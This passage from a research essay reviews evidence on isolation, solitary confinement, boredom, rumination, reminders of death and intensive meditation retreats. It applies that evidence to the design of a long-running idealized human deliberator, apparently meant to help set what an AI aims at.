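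All these people had company, but the French explorer Michel Siffre began living alone in caves in the 1960s to find out how the body keeps time without clocks or daylight. *Living without Light–Dark Cycle* (Gabel, Delaunay and colleagues, 2023) reports that his experiments put the body's natural day at about 24.5 hours. In 1972 he spent about six months alone in a Texas cave and, by his own account, became deeply depressed.

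Cave researchers have mostly measured sleep and the sense of time. *Human Physiology During Exposure to the Cave Environment*, a systematic review, describes a two-month stay during which people took longer and longer to count out what they thought was two minutes. Reactions also slowed in long stays, but some of these results come from one person. There are too few solo stays to say what share of people would be badly affected.

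### Prisoners in solitary confinement

Far more people are isolated in prisons than in caves. In 1979, guards at Walpole prison in Massachusetts shut the solid steel outer doors on some of the solitary cells and took away radios, televisions and everything to read except the Bible. Fifteen prisoners sued, and a court ordered psychiatric evaluations. Two psychiatrists interviewed 14 of the prisoners, who had typically been isolated for two months. *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (Grassian, 1983) reports the findings.

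| Symptom | Prisoners out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Unbearable sensitivity to noises, smells or other sensations | 11 |
| Severe anxiety | 10 |
| Trouble with thinking, concentration or memory | 8 |
| Distorted perception, including hallucinations | 7 |
| Uncontrollable fantasies of revenge | 6 |
| Paranoid fears | 6 |
| Sudden violence, including self-harm | 5 |

Several prisoners tried to keep their minds in order by reciting lists of presidents or state capitals. All of them said their symptoms eased, usually within hours, whenever they were let out of isolation for a while.

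These men were trying to win a lawsuit, and the study had no comparison group. Grassian thought they had played down their symptoms, because many said at first that solitary didn't bother them. But the interviewers then had to press them, which may have led some to exaggerate. The quick relief is better evidence that isolation caused the symptoms, although it too comes from the prisoners' own accounts.

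The psychologist Craig Haney later found high rates of anxiety, brooding and irrational anger among 100 prisoners in a Californian isolation unit. He compared the prisoners with the general public, so some of the difference could come from prison itself or from the kind of prisoner who ends up in isolation. In a later review, *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018), Haney called the findings on solitary confinement since the early nineteenth century "strikingly consistent".

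*A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2013) didn't fit that pattern. It followed 270 male prisoners in Colorado for a year. Some spent 23 hours a day alone in a cell, while others lived in ordinary prisons or in a prison for people with severe mental illness. About every three months, the prisoners answered 53 questions about psychological symptoms. The researchers expected the isolated prisoners to get worse, and those with a mental illness to get worse fastest. Instead, all the groups improved slightly, at about the same rate.

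O'Keefe and colleagues were surprised because they had seen prisoners in crisis in isolation. They thought the most likely explanation was that everyone had joined the study during a crisis, which then passed. They also pointed out that tests three months apart could miss short breakdowns, and that Colorado's isolated prisoners could earn a television and had access to a library and classes.

Critics attacked the method. Haney wrote that the "comparison groups were not comparable", in a passage quoted by Solitary Watch (2026), which campaigns against solitary confinement. A commentary, *The Effects of Solitary Confinement*, suggested that isolation might have harmed the prisoners before the study began. Most prisoners sent to long-term isolation were already in punishment cells when they took the first test. If they had reached their worst point by then, a year of further tests wouldn't show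 a decline.

This explains why the isolated prisoners didn't get worse, but not why the others improved no faster. If isolation was still doing harm, people who had left it should have recovered sooner, as the men at Walpole said they did. But they might not have recovered sooner if they kept going back into isolation, and the commentary also mentions this kind of contamination between the groups. One of the Colorado researchers later wrote for the National Institute of Justice that the findings "seemed to divide the sides even further".

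*Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined five studies of 4,517 prisoners and used only the first three months of the Colorado data to limit these problems. The average prisoner who had been in solitary had worse symptoms than about 67% of those who hadn't. The paper also describes two smaller studies that followed people over time. Isolated prisoners in Denmark stayed depressed while others got better, but isolated prisoners in Canada improved over two months.

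It seems fairly clear that solitary confinement seriously harms some people and that the average harm is moderate. The harm probably depends on the conditions. For example, a prisoner in Colorado with a television and a course to finish was much less deprived than one at Walpole with a Bible and a 60-watt bulb.

### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

Even short periods with nothing to do can lead people to behave oddly. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked students to sit alone for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students could also press a button to receive an electric shock, which they had all felt beforehand. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again, 18 pressed the button at least once. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather hurt themselves than be alone with their thoughts.

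In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the data and disagreed. The students had rated their thinking time as somewhat enjoyable on average, and the shock as only slightly unpleasant. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 said they were curious about the shock or interested in its effects. Most had spent the time thinking about things like parties and beach holidays.

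In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) pointed out that the students already knew what the shock felt like, and that people often invent reasons for their behavior afterwards. They added that in their other experiments, 32% to 54% of people admitted to breaking the instruction to just think, for example by using their phones.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested whether people shock themselves to distract themselves from thinking or out of curiosity. They gave 70 people a choice of four buttons for a weak, familiar, strong or random shock. Anyone who only wanted a distraction should have picked the weak one, but 62 of the 70 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind. In a later experiment, people still gave themselves painful shocks when they had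 help thinking of something pleasant. Curiosity seems the better explanation, though people who were more bored pressed the buttons more often.

Hugh would have a question to work on and a library, so he would be in a much better position than these students. But if up to half of people can't spend 15 minutes just thinking when asked, designers should expect him to look for other things to do, and it may be better to provide some.

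### Company, control, stimulation and time

Solitary confinement deprives people of company, control over their lives and most of what interests them. The other cases deprive them of fewer of these things.

| Setting | Company | Control | Things to do | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars simulation | Five others | Free to leave | Regular work and experiments | 520 days |
| Concordia | Around a dozen others | Volunteers, but unable to leave in winter | Work, but few entertainments | About 10 months |
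| Solo cave stays | None | Volunteers | Few | Up to about 6 months |
| Walpole | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | 11 days to 10 months |
| Colorado | Almost none | Very little | Television, books and classes | Followed for a year |

Whether people choose their isolation probably matters a lot. According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, almost every study of people isolated against their will for ten days or more has found some harm, while some religious hermits say that solitude does them good. But people who choose solitude are also the most likely to cope with it, so temperament may explain some of the difference.

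The men in Moscow reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. They could avoid an annoying crewmate, but they had to follow instructions from outside. A long-lived thinker might come to resent the checkers in the same way, especially if they could undo years of his work by restoring an earlier copy.

The evidence about stimulation is more anecdotal. At India's Maitri station in Antarctica, psychological problems are rare, and *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions* suggests that the station's games, library and television may be the reason. The milder results from Colorado also fit this idea, but the prisoners there differed from those at Walpole in many other ways.

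*Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that a 105-day pilot for the Mars simulation produced little change in stress or sleep. The 520-day crew had more trouble, but most of it began early. Over a year or two, the conditions of confinement seem to matter more than its length.

To separate the effects of company and stimulation, researchers could pay volunteers to live alone in a comfortable room for 30 days, and decide at random who gets a daily conversation and who gets a library. With about 160 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of either one as large as the effect Luigi and colleagues found in prisons. Volunteers could leave whenever they liked, so the experiment wouldn't show how isolation affects people who can't leave.

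An idealized thinker doesn't have to go without company, control or stimulation. The 2012 proposal could shorten H's lonely early period by starting with several people who already know each other and giving them books, music and a clock. The deliberation would still take a very long time, though, and some philosophers think that endless time would by itself ruin a life.

### Whether an endless life would be boring

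Bernard Williams made the best-known case for this in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, named after a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has taken an elixir of life. In Williams's telling, Elina Makropulos is 342 years old and has been 42 for 300 of them. She is bored and indifferent to everything, though she isn't ill or locked up. She eventually refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

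Williams thought that people keep going because of what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see their children grow up. These desires give them a reason to stay alive, whereas they want a comfortable bed only if they are going to be alive anyway. He argued that a person with a fixed character has a limited supply of categorical desires. After 300 years, everything that could happen to a woman like Elina and mean something to her had already happened.

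She might never run out of interests if they kept changing, from singing to geology and then to something else. But Williams asked whether a person with completely different interests in a thousand years' time would still be her. Even if so, he doubted that her present self would have any reason to look forward to that life. A thinker will therefore exhaust his interests if his character stays fixed, but if it keeps changing, he may stop being the person whose judgement the designers wanted.

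John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures run out, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that you can, but many don't. People go back to good food, sex, music and prayer all their lives, and Fischer saw no reason why they should ever stop enjoying them, provided they don't have the same one all the time. He also thought Williams asked too much of an endless life, since ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living.

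Whether this works over ten thousand years depends on how completely a pleasure recovers. Suppose Hugh hears his favorite symphony every three years, and each performance permanently removes a thousandth of the pleasure he still takes in it. After 60 years he has heard it 20 times and lost 2% of the pleasure. After 10,000 years he has heard it more than 3,300 times and has less than 4% left. If the pleasure recovered fully each time, he could enjoy the symphony forever. Asking eighty-year-olds about music couldn't show which case is true, because they would never notice a 2% loss.

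Fischer's pleasures also don't solve the designers' problem, because the designers need Hugh to stay interested in the question. He could still be happy with his dinners and his symphony after 2,000 years of not caring about fish. Answering a question is more like climbing the mountain, since few people want to work out the same proof twice. New questions may never run out, but the designers can't count on Hugh finding them interesting.

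Williams considered a person who stays absorbed in intellectual work forever, and thought that if he lost himself in it completely enough, it would be doubtful that the life was still his. Fischer answered that people who lose themselves in their work are only thinking about something other than themselves. A mathematician who forgets lunch while working on a proof is still the same person. Fischer seems right about this, which is encouraging for long deliberation, but it doesn't show that the absorption would last.

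Fischer also thought that a changing character was less of a problem than Williams suggested. People's interests change a great deal between 20 and 70, and most people don't see this as a kind of death if they can accept how the changes came about. This is close to the test for an endorsed change, though the first Hugh might struggle to apply it to a Hugh whose interests had changed 300 times.

A reset avoids both halves of the dilemma, because Hugh's character stays fixed but he can't get tired of anything he doesn't remember. If Elina had gone back every morning to her first day of being 42, with no memory of the 300 years since, she would have found the day as interesting as she did the first time. The designers only have to check that Hugh's interest in a question lasts for two hours.

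The drawback is that he can't keep new interests either. If one copy becomes fascinated by the nervous systems of fish, he can only leave a note about them for a later copy, who would rather think about housing.

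## Whether dwelling on ultimate questions causes distress

In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book I of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described how his own questions had made him miserable. He had argued that people believe in cause and effect only out of habit, and that reason, applied strictly by its own rules, undermines every belief. By the end he was ready to treat no opinion as more likely than any other. He asked, "Where am I, or what?" and felt like a "strange uncouth monster" whom nobody would keep company with.

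No argument got Hume out of this state. He had dinner, played backgammon and talked with his friends, and after three or four hours his speculations seemed so cold and ridiculous that he couldn't bring himself to return to them. He felt like burning his books. But once he had tired of company and spent some time alone in his room or walking by a river, he became curious about morality and government, and went back to philosophy.

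Hume's cure for philosophical despair was to dine and play backgammon with friends. A copy of a person who deliberates for only two hours would run out of time before the cure worked. Resetting the copy would end the despair sooner, but the copy would have to write its answer first, while still in despair. Someone deliberating alone for much longer would have time for the cure but might have no friends to dine with. Hume also noticed that his opinions weakened when nobody else agreed with them, so a thinker like him might need company to maintain his beliefs as well as his mood.

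Hume's opinion of philosophy changed with his mood, although he had found no new argument for or against it. Whether he thought such questions were worth pursuing would have depended on when he was asked, for example before or after dinner. However, he was only one person, and he was writing for effect, so he may have exaggerated his despair.

### Brooding and curiosity

Susan Nolen-Hoeksema studied rumination, in which people keep dwelling on their distress, its causes and its consequences without doing anything about it. Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell distinguished rumination from reflection by motive. *Characteristics of positive and negative autobiographical memories central to identity* quotes them as attributing rumination to "perceived threats, losses, or injustices to the self" and reflection to curiosity. *Relationship between rumination, self-compassion, and psychological health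 among Japanese university students* reports that they linked rumination to neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, and reflection to openness to new ideas.

On this view, thinking about the same question could affect Hume very differently in despair than by the river. Later research mostly supports this distinction between brooding and reflection. *Decoding ruminative reflection in healthy individuals* describes studies in which people who brooded more had more symptoms of depression, both at the time and later. People who reflected more did not, once the researchers accounted for brooding. But in *Brooding and neuroticism are strongly interrelated manifestations of the phenome of depression*, depressed patients scored higher than healthy people on both, and brooding was more strongly linked to depression. A curious thinker may start to brood if he makes no progress, so designers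 shouldn't assume that Hugh's curiosity will last.

In these studies, people report how they think about themselves and their feelings. Whether fish are conscious is a much less personal question, but a question about death could easily become one about Hugh's own death.

The wording of a question may matter too. *Differences Between Subclinical Ruminators and Reflectors in Narrating Autobiographical Memories* describes rumination as circular and abstract, and reflection as directed at a specific problem. Suppose the top node receives the question "Does anything matter?" and asks other copies what people would lose if nobody had children after 2100, or whether a painless death can harm the person who dies. These questions are still gloomy, but a copy can make progress on them in two hours.

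### Searching for meaning

Michael Steger and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures having meaning in life separately from searching for it. According to *The Complexities of "Minding the Gap"*, people rate statements such as "I understand my life's meaning" and "I am searching for meaning in life" from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true).

*Anxiety and Depression in a Non-Clinical Sample of Young Polish Adults* cites a study by Steger and colleagues of people aged 18 to 24. Depression correlated at −0.53 with having meaning and at 0.25 with searching for it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 68% of people with less meaning than the median were more depressed than the median, as were about 58% of people who searched more than the median. The link with searching is fairly weak, and in another study the paper cites, it appeared only in women.

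If the deliberation postpones its answer for ten thousand years, Hugh could be searching the whole time. But he could still find his life meaningful because he thought the work was important, even without knowing what is ultimately valuable. The figures suggest that whether he finds his life meaningful matters more than whether he is still searching. A short session gives him little chance to find meaning, so the designers should choose someone who already has it when they take the snapshot.

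### What philosophers believe and how they feel

Professional philosophers have spent years on questions like these. In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson asked 314 of them, mostly professors, about their mental health and their views on 30 philosophical topics. Counting each possible answer separately gave 70 views. Checking that many could produce results by chance, so the researchers used a strict test that corrected for the number of views.

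Only one view had a link with anxiety and depression that passed the test. Philosophers who denied free will, about 13% of the group, tended to have more symptoms (a correlation of 0.21) and to be less satisfied with their lives (−0.24). These correlations account for only about 4% of the variation in symptoms and 6% of the variation in life satisfaction. Denying that God or objective moral truths exist had no link that passed the test.

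That is somewhat reassuring, but with 314 people, the test had only about a one in four chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.15. Yaden and Anderson also compared philosophers only with one another, so their results don't show whether philosophers are less happy than other people. Those who found the questions unbearable may already have left the profession.

Yaden and Anderson mention the philosopher and psychologist William James, who had long been depressed and was helped by deciding that his first act of free will would be to believe in free will. That may have been sensible for James, but the designers want to know what Hugh would conclude about free will, not which conclusion would cheer him up. If a question distresses Hugh enough, he may accept the first comforting answer, and he could then seem perfectly healthy to anyone who checked on him.

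### Doubts that no answer settles

Some people can't stop asking ultimate questions. According to *Differences Between Subclinical Ruminators and Reflectors*, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder ruminate by asking for reasons for things that others take for granted. For example, somebody might ask how they know that other people are real, accept an answer, and then start to doubt it.

Philosophers ask for reasons like this too, but most of them can take a break from it. The tree of copies could make it harder to stop. A copy who doubts that his reasoning is reliable might ask another copy to check it, and that copy might have the same doubt and ask a third. The question doesn't get any smaller as the copies pass it on. A limit on the number of copies would stop the recursion, but the last copy would still have to answer the question.

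People with depersonalization feel detached from their own thoughts or body, as if watching themselves from outside, though they usually know this is only a feeling. People sometimes report it during intensive meditation. When Hume asked "Where am I, or what?", he was describing doubts about what he could know, though the question sounds similar to depersonalization. A good evening with friends got rid of his doubts.

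Clinical descriptions cover people who are already ill, so they can't show how many healthy people would develop these symptoms from working on philosophy. They do give the designers warning signs to look for, such as a thinker who keeps asking for the same reassurance or says that his surroundings no longer seem real.

### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people are uncomfortable knowing that they will die, and they protect themselves by holding on to their culture's values. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked some Americans to imagine their own death and others to imagine watching television. Those who had imagined dying expressed more pro-American views. If this happens reliably, every copy who works on a question about death could become more attached to his own country's values.

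In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 people. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had helped design, and others wrote their own. The average effect was only 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

Three defenders of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, replied that Klein and colleagues hadn't followed their own published plan. The defenders read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per laboratory. When they included only studies that met this minimum, they found a significant effect.

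Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalyzed the data both ways in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. The defenders' main analyses used 225 to 699 people from seven laboratories, depending on who counted as a suitable participant. With all 699, the data were about twice as likely if there was no effect as if there was the same positive effect in every laboratory. With the two smaller groups, the data favored an effect by less than 1.3 to 1, which is too weak to settle the question. With 2,211 people from all 21 laboratories, the data favored no effect by about 10 to 1. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried 45 ways of choosing the data, and only two favored an effect, both by less than 2 to 1.

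Other replications have failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found that reminders of death didn't make people more patriotic or produce the expected bodily responses. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported further failures in *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*.

Writing about death seems to keep it on people's minds for a short time. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain. The students then filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could become death-related words such as "coffin" or "grave". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average. Within that group, students who read a news article about a renovated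 hotel before the word task produced 0.2 fewer than those who went straight to it. The article may have distracted them a little, as backgammon distracted Hume from his philosophical worries, although Rife and colleagues didn't measure mood.

These experiments make it unlikely that briefly thinking about death changes people's politics much. They provide less evidence about distress, and very little about the effects of thinking about death for years.

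### Whether the questions cause the distress

Most of the links between distress and ultimate questions could exist even if the questions did no harm, because distressed people may be more likely to ask them. Suppose 10% of people are distressed, and 40% of them often think about the point of life, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then about 18% of the people who often think about it are distressed, compared with about 8% of those who don't. A survey would find this link even if thinking about the question had caused no distress.

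The distress and the doubt could also have a common cause. For example, not having a secure job may make a philosopher depressed, and may also make her doubt free will because she feels she has so little control over her life.

There is better evidence that rumination does harm. Rumination predicts later symptoms of depression, and *Attentional Disengagement Deficits Predict Brooding, but Not Reflection, Over a One-Year Period* describes laboratory studies in which experimenters put people in a bad mood and then led some of them to ruminate, which prolonged the mood. *Intolerance of uncertainty fuels depressive symptoms through rumination* argues that people who find uncertainty hard to bear become more depressed because they ruminate more. Such people would be poor choices for a deliberation that may leave its main questions open for centuries.

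How someone thinks about a question probably matters more than its subject. A calm, curious person might work on death and consciousness for years without becoming unhappy, while someone who is already low could come to dread these subjects.

### Distress within two hours

A low mood within a two-hour session is quite plausible, since the laboratory studies of rumination measured changes over short periods. A depressive disorder is not plausible in that time, because doctors normally diagnose one only after symptoms have lasted at least two weeks. The designers should worry most about taking the snapshot when Hugh is slightly sad, because every copy would start out sad and a question about death would give it a reason to stay that way.

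A distressed copy could affect the next reader even without passing on its mood. Suppose a despairing copy is asked whether the far future is worth protecting, and writes that protecting it makes no difference. A cheerful reader might find this as cold and strained as Hume found his speculations when he returned to them after dinner, and ignore it. But he might also accept it as a considered judgement and build on it. If another copy rewrites the answer in a neutral tone to protect readers from the gloom, it also removes the main clue that something was wrong. And if the reader rejects every gloomy answer, he will miss the ones that are gloomy for good reasons.

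Researchers could test how common the problem is by randomly assigning people to spend two hours on either ultimate questions or equally difficult questions about tax law, and asking about their mood every half hour. If 2% of the tax group became clearly distressed, they would need about 1,140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 4% in the ultimate-questions group. This would take about 4,600 hours of participants' time.

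To test whether distress spreads through written answers, researchers could show a sad film to half of another group, ask the whole group the same questions, and give their answers to people who hadn't seen the film. They should compare these readers' conclusions as well as their moods, because someone can accept a hopeless answer and still feel fine.

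## What intensive meditation retreats show about prolonged introspection

On a meditation retreat, healthy volunteers look inward for many hours a day over days, weeks or months, usually in silence and with few distractions. They have food, teachers and company, and unlike prisoners in solitary confinement, they are free to leave. This makes retreats the best available evidence on how prolonged introspection affects people in good conditions.

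On a typical retreat, people get up early and alternate between sitting and walking meditation until the evening, with breaks for meals, a talk and an occasional meeting with a teacher. Many start by following their breath and bringing their attention back when it wanders. In insight meditation, or Vipassana, they also observe thoughts, feelings and sensations as these come and go. Ten hours a day for ten days comes to 100 hours, or fifty two-hour sessions. Unlike a copy of Hugh, who would remember only one such session, the meditator remembers all fifty.

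### Meditators who ran into trouble

Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhists about difficult experiences they attributed to meditation (*The varieties of contemplative experience*, 2017). Most had practised for thousands of hours, and 60% taught meditation. For 43 of the 60, the difficulties began during or just after a retreat. About 41% were meditating for ten hours a day or more at the time, but a quarter were meditating for an hour or less.

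Fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia affected 82% of participants, though 75% also described pleasant feelings such as bliss. Some 42% had hallucinations, visions or illusions, and a third noticed changes in abilities such as memory and concentration. The median duration of symptoms was between one and three years. For 73%, the symptoms moderately or severely impaired at least one part of life. Moderate impairment meant losing a quarter to half of one's usual functioning for a while, or needing outpatient treatment. Ten people, or 17%, had to go to hospital.

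None of this shows how common such trouble is, because Lindahl and colleagues sought out people who had experienced it and excluded four volunteers who had nothing difficult to report. But the interviews give some reason to think meditation caused the symptoms. About 60% of participants said their symptoms eased when they practised less, and about the same share said the symptoms returned when they resumed.

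Seven of the 60 ran into difficulties within their first ten days of practice, but a quarter had already been meditating for more than ten years. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to test a thinker in advance, because a short trial like the one the Mars simulation seemed to support would have missed many of these meditators. Some of them, though, may only have become vulnerable when they went on a longer retreat.

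### Why the estimates differ so much

For *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (2025), Nicholas Van Dam and colleagues asked 886 American meditators in several ways about their experiences.

| What people reported | Share of the 886 |
|---|---|
| Any unusual experience | 96.6% |
| At least one item on a checklist of adverse effects | 78.3% |
| An adverse effect, on a different questionnaire | 58.4% |
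| A challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 31.4% |
| Adverse effects that made it harder to function | 9.1% |

All five figures are for the same people. An unusual experience could be a feeling of great bliss, so the first row is very weak evidence of harm.

Lasting harm is much rarer. In *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*, Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021) surveyed 434 Americans who had tried meditation at least once. Half reported at least one adverse effect from a list, and 10.6% said these effects had made it harder to function. Only 1.2%, about five people, had been impaired for a month or longer.

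In meditation courses, too, unpleasant experiences are more common than harm. Willoughby Britton and colleagues studied 96 people who took an eight-week course in mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which teaches meditation as part of psychological treatment. About 58% had unpleasant experiences, while 6% had problems that interfered with their lives for more than a month. In two groups studied by Ruth Baer and colleagues, between 67% and 73% had unpleasant experiences, but only 2% to 7% thought the course had left them worse off.

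Estimates of harm also depend on whether researchers ask about it or wait for people to mention it. A 2020 review by Miguel Farias and colleagues found adverse effects in 3.7% of people in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies, according to Goldberg and colleagues. Most experiments on meditation didn't ask about such effects, and people are reluctant to complain to a teacher or researcher unprompted. Lindahl and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting for complaints can miss more than 95% of cases. At that rate, if a third of participants would report trouble when asked, researchers who waited might hear from fewer than 2%.

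Even a small change in how a question is worded can alter how many meditators report bad experiences. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of people with anxiety or depression who used a meditation app. They asked the first group about "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experiences, and 27.9% reported some. They asked the second group only about distressing experiences, and 10.1% reported some. The second group was also less anxious at the start, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But when the same second group went through a checklist, 41.9% ticked at least one item.

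The questions about functioning are the most useful to the designers. A copy of Hugh can still give a good answer if he feels uneasy for ten minutes, but probably not if he can't concentrate.

### Comparisons with people who weren't meditating

People who have just started meditating may blame it for distress they would have had anyway. In the second app group, some people took the lessons about well-being but meditated for less than five minutes or not at all. They attributed distressing experiences to the app about as often as those who had meditated. But they chose to do little or no meditation, so they may have differed from the others in some way that affected the comparison.

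In a larger study, *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 5,049 British and American adults to either follow a guided meditation or use the internet as usual for five or ten minutes. About 4% had a distressing experience. This was no more common among the meditators, whose mood was also less likely to get worse. The comparison sets a low standard for safety, since it shows only that a few minutes of meditation are about as safe as a few minutes online.

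Longer programs have come out well too. Matthew Hirshberg and colleagues examined the records of 2,311 people who took mindfulness-based stress reduction, a standard eight-week course. About 4% got substantially worse, roughly the same as or less than in a group still waiting to take it. (Having to wait for help may itself make some people feel worse, though researchers disagree about this.)

The best comparison for retreats is *Peak Experiences During Insight Mindfulness Meditation Retreats* (Hadash, Veksler and colleagues, 2024), which followed 96 people who had signed up for six-day retreats and 47 people of similar age and meditation experience who stayed at home. Seventeen kinds of intense experience were more common on retreat, mostly pleasant ones such as a deep sense of peace. Fourteen others, including flashbacks and overwhelming sadness, were mostly unpleasant and occurred at similar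 rates in both groups. Two weeks later, people said that even most of the unpleasant experiences had done them more good than harm.

This is good evidence against the idea that six days of introspection upset most people. But the study was too small to rule out a fairly large increase in a particular problem. If 20% of the people at home felt overwhelming sadness, the rate on retreat would have had to reach about 43% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare breakdowns would have been even harder to detect. If none of the 96 had broken down, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%. A later report, *The Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Retreats on Mental Health* (Hadash, Dar and Bernstein, 2025), found no evidence of adverse effects among 135 people, but it appears to draw on mostly the same participants.

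Equal rates of worsening with and without meditation can also hide harm. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 would get worse over two months without meditating. If meditation prevents 50 of those cases and causes 40 new ones, 90 people get worse, and a trial would show that meditation is slightly protective. That is good news for a health service, which treats many people, but the designers of a deliberation have only Hugh, and he could be one of the 40 people whom meditation makes worse.

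### How many hours, and for whom

Several studies suggest that meditating more leads to more bad experiences. Van Dam and colleagues found more adverse effects among people who had been on retreats, and UCL's *Study examines incidence of unpleasant experiences while meditating* reports the same pattern in a survey of 1,232 regular meditators. But the retreats may not be the cause. People who go on them have often meditated for years, which gives them more time to have a bad experience, and they may already have been troubled when they signed up.

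Studies that tracked how long people practised provide better evidence, though it is mixed. In Britton and colleagues' eight-week courses, adverse effects increased with the amount of practice, which averaged over 32 hours. Beloborodova and colleagues found no such link in their first group, which averaged less than four hours. In Simonsson and colleagues' experiment, the odds of a distressing experience were 42% higher in ten minutes than in five. That comparison seems to include the people using the internet, so it may only show that a distressing experience is more likely in a longer period.

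If the harm comes from accumulated hours of introspection, resets should prevent nearly all of it, because no copy deliberates for more than two hours. The solitary thinker, at eight hours a day, would pass 10,000 hours in his fourth year. Many experienced meditators have reached that total, but he would still have more than 9,996 years left.

Some people are more vulnerable to meditation's adverse effects than others. Goldberg and colleagues found these effects more often among people who had suffered adversity in childhood. In *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation*, a survey of 1,370 regular meditators, unpleasant experiences were more common among those with an existing mental illness. Loneliness predicted trouble in both groups studied by Beloborodova and colleagues, which is another reason to give a long-lived thinker company from the start.

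Psychosis can return during an intensive retreat even after years without symptoms. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman who had recovered from a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier and had been well since. Three days into a seven-day retreat with very little social contact, she saw people's faces turn demonic and heard voices.

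Screening people would help, but it couldn't guarantee that those selected would be safe. About two-thirds of the people Lindahl and colleagues interviewed had no psychiatric history before their difficulties began. Simonsson and colleagues tried to use people's earlier self-reports to predict who would become distressed. Given one person who became distressed and one who didn't, their best model would correctly identify the distressed person about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

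### Three months of practice and better attention

The Shamatha Project is the best-known study of a long retreat. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, it began in Colorado in 2007 and followed 60 experienced meditators. For three months, they spent about five hours a day, or roughly 450 hours in total, training their attention and doing some compassion practice. The researchers compared them with a matched group on the waiting list.

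*The Influence of Buddhist Meditation Traditions on the Autonomic System and Attention* describes one of the tests, by Katherine MacLean and colleagues. Participants watched lines appear one at a time on a screen and pressed a button whenever they saw a short one, which was one time in ten. Before the retreat, their ability to tell short lines from long ones declined during the test, much as people's performance did in Mackworth's clock test. The decline was smaller halfway through the retreat and at the end. The project also found that participants' well-being improved and that they handled their emotions better.

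So 450 hours of introspection can leave people better at concentrating, which is evidence against the fear that prolonged introspection always wears the mind down. However, the 29 people in this part of the study had already meditated for 2,668 hours on average, so anyone who reacted badly to meditation had probably given it up long before. People who have just spent three months training their attention may also try harder on an attention test. In *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, people who took the eight-week stress-reduction course did no better than those who took a different course. Eight weeks may have been too short to help, or part of the benefit in Colorado may have come from motivation.

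The designers could send Hugh on a retreat before taking his snapshot, so that every copy started with better attention. They should then wait several months after he got back. Of the people Lindahl and colleagues interviewed, 47% described difficulty returning to ordinary life after intensive practice, and a snapshot taken during that period would pass the difficulty on to every copy. A retreat can also change more than attention, so the designers would have to check that Hugh still had the judgement they wanted to copy.

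### Changes that people are glad of

Nearly half of Lindahl and colleagues' participants said meditation had changed their view of themselves or of reality, and 78% reported changes in their motivation or goals. For 53%, the boundary between themselves and other people or the world had shifted or dissolved, which could be blissful, terrifying or merely interesting. A quarter had felt at some point that nobody was performing their actions.

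Many people welcome such changes. The meditators interviewed by Wood, Kock and colleagues described intense changes in their sense of self as transformative, and said they had found new ways of seeing the world and acting in it. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, people who had suffered adverse effects were as glad to have meditated as those who had suffered none.

But the altruist who read the novel would also be glad to have become an egoist. Researchers could recruit judges who still have the old outlook from a waiting list like the Shamatha Project's, since people on the list resemble the retreat's participants but haven't yet changed. Researchers could show them how a returning meditator came to care less about her career and more about strangers, and ask if they would accept the same change. They would probably be too generous, because they already want what the retreat offers.

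Outsiders often can't tell from the experience itself whether something has gone wrong. Lindahl and colleagues found little agreement among meditators and teachers about which experiences were goals of the practice and which were side effects. Delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs, which 47% of participants reported, were the hardest category to define. A later analysis of the same interviews, *I was trying to save the world*, takes its title from one meditator's description of such a belief. A doctor would normally be concerned to hear a patient say this, but Hugh could say it truthfully if his answer determined what a powerful AI would aim at.

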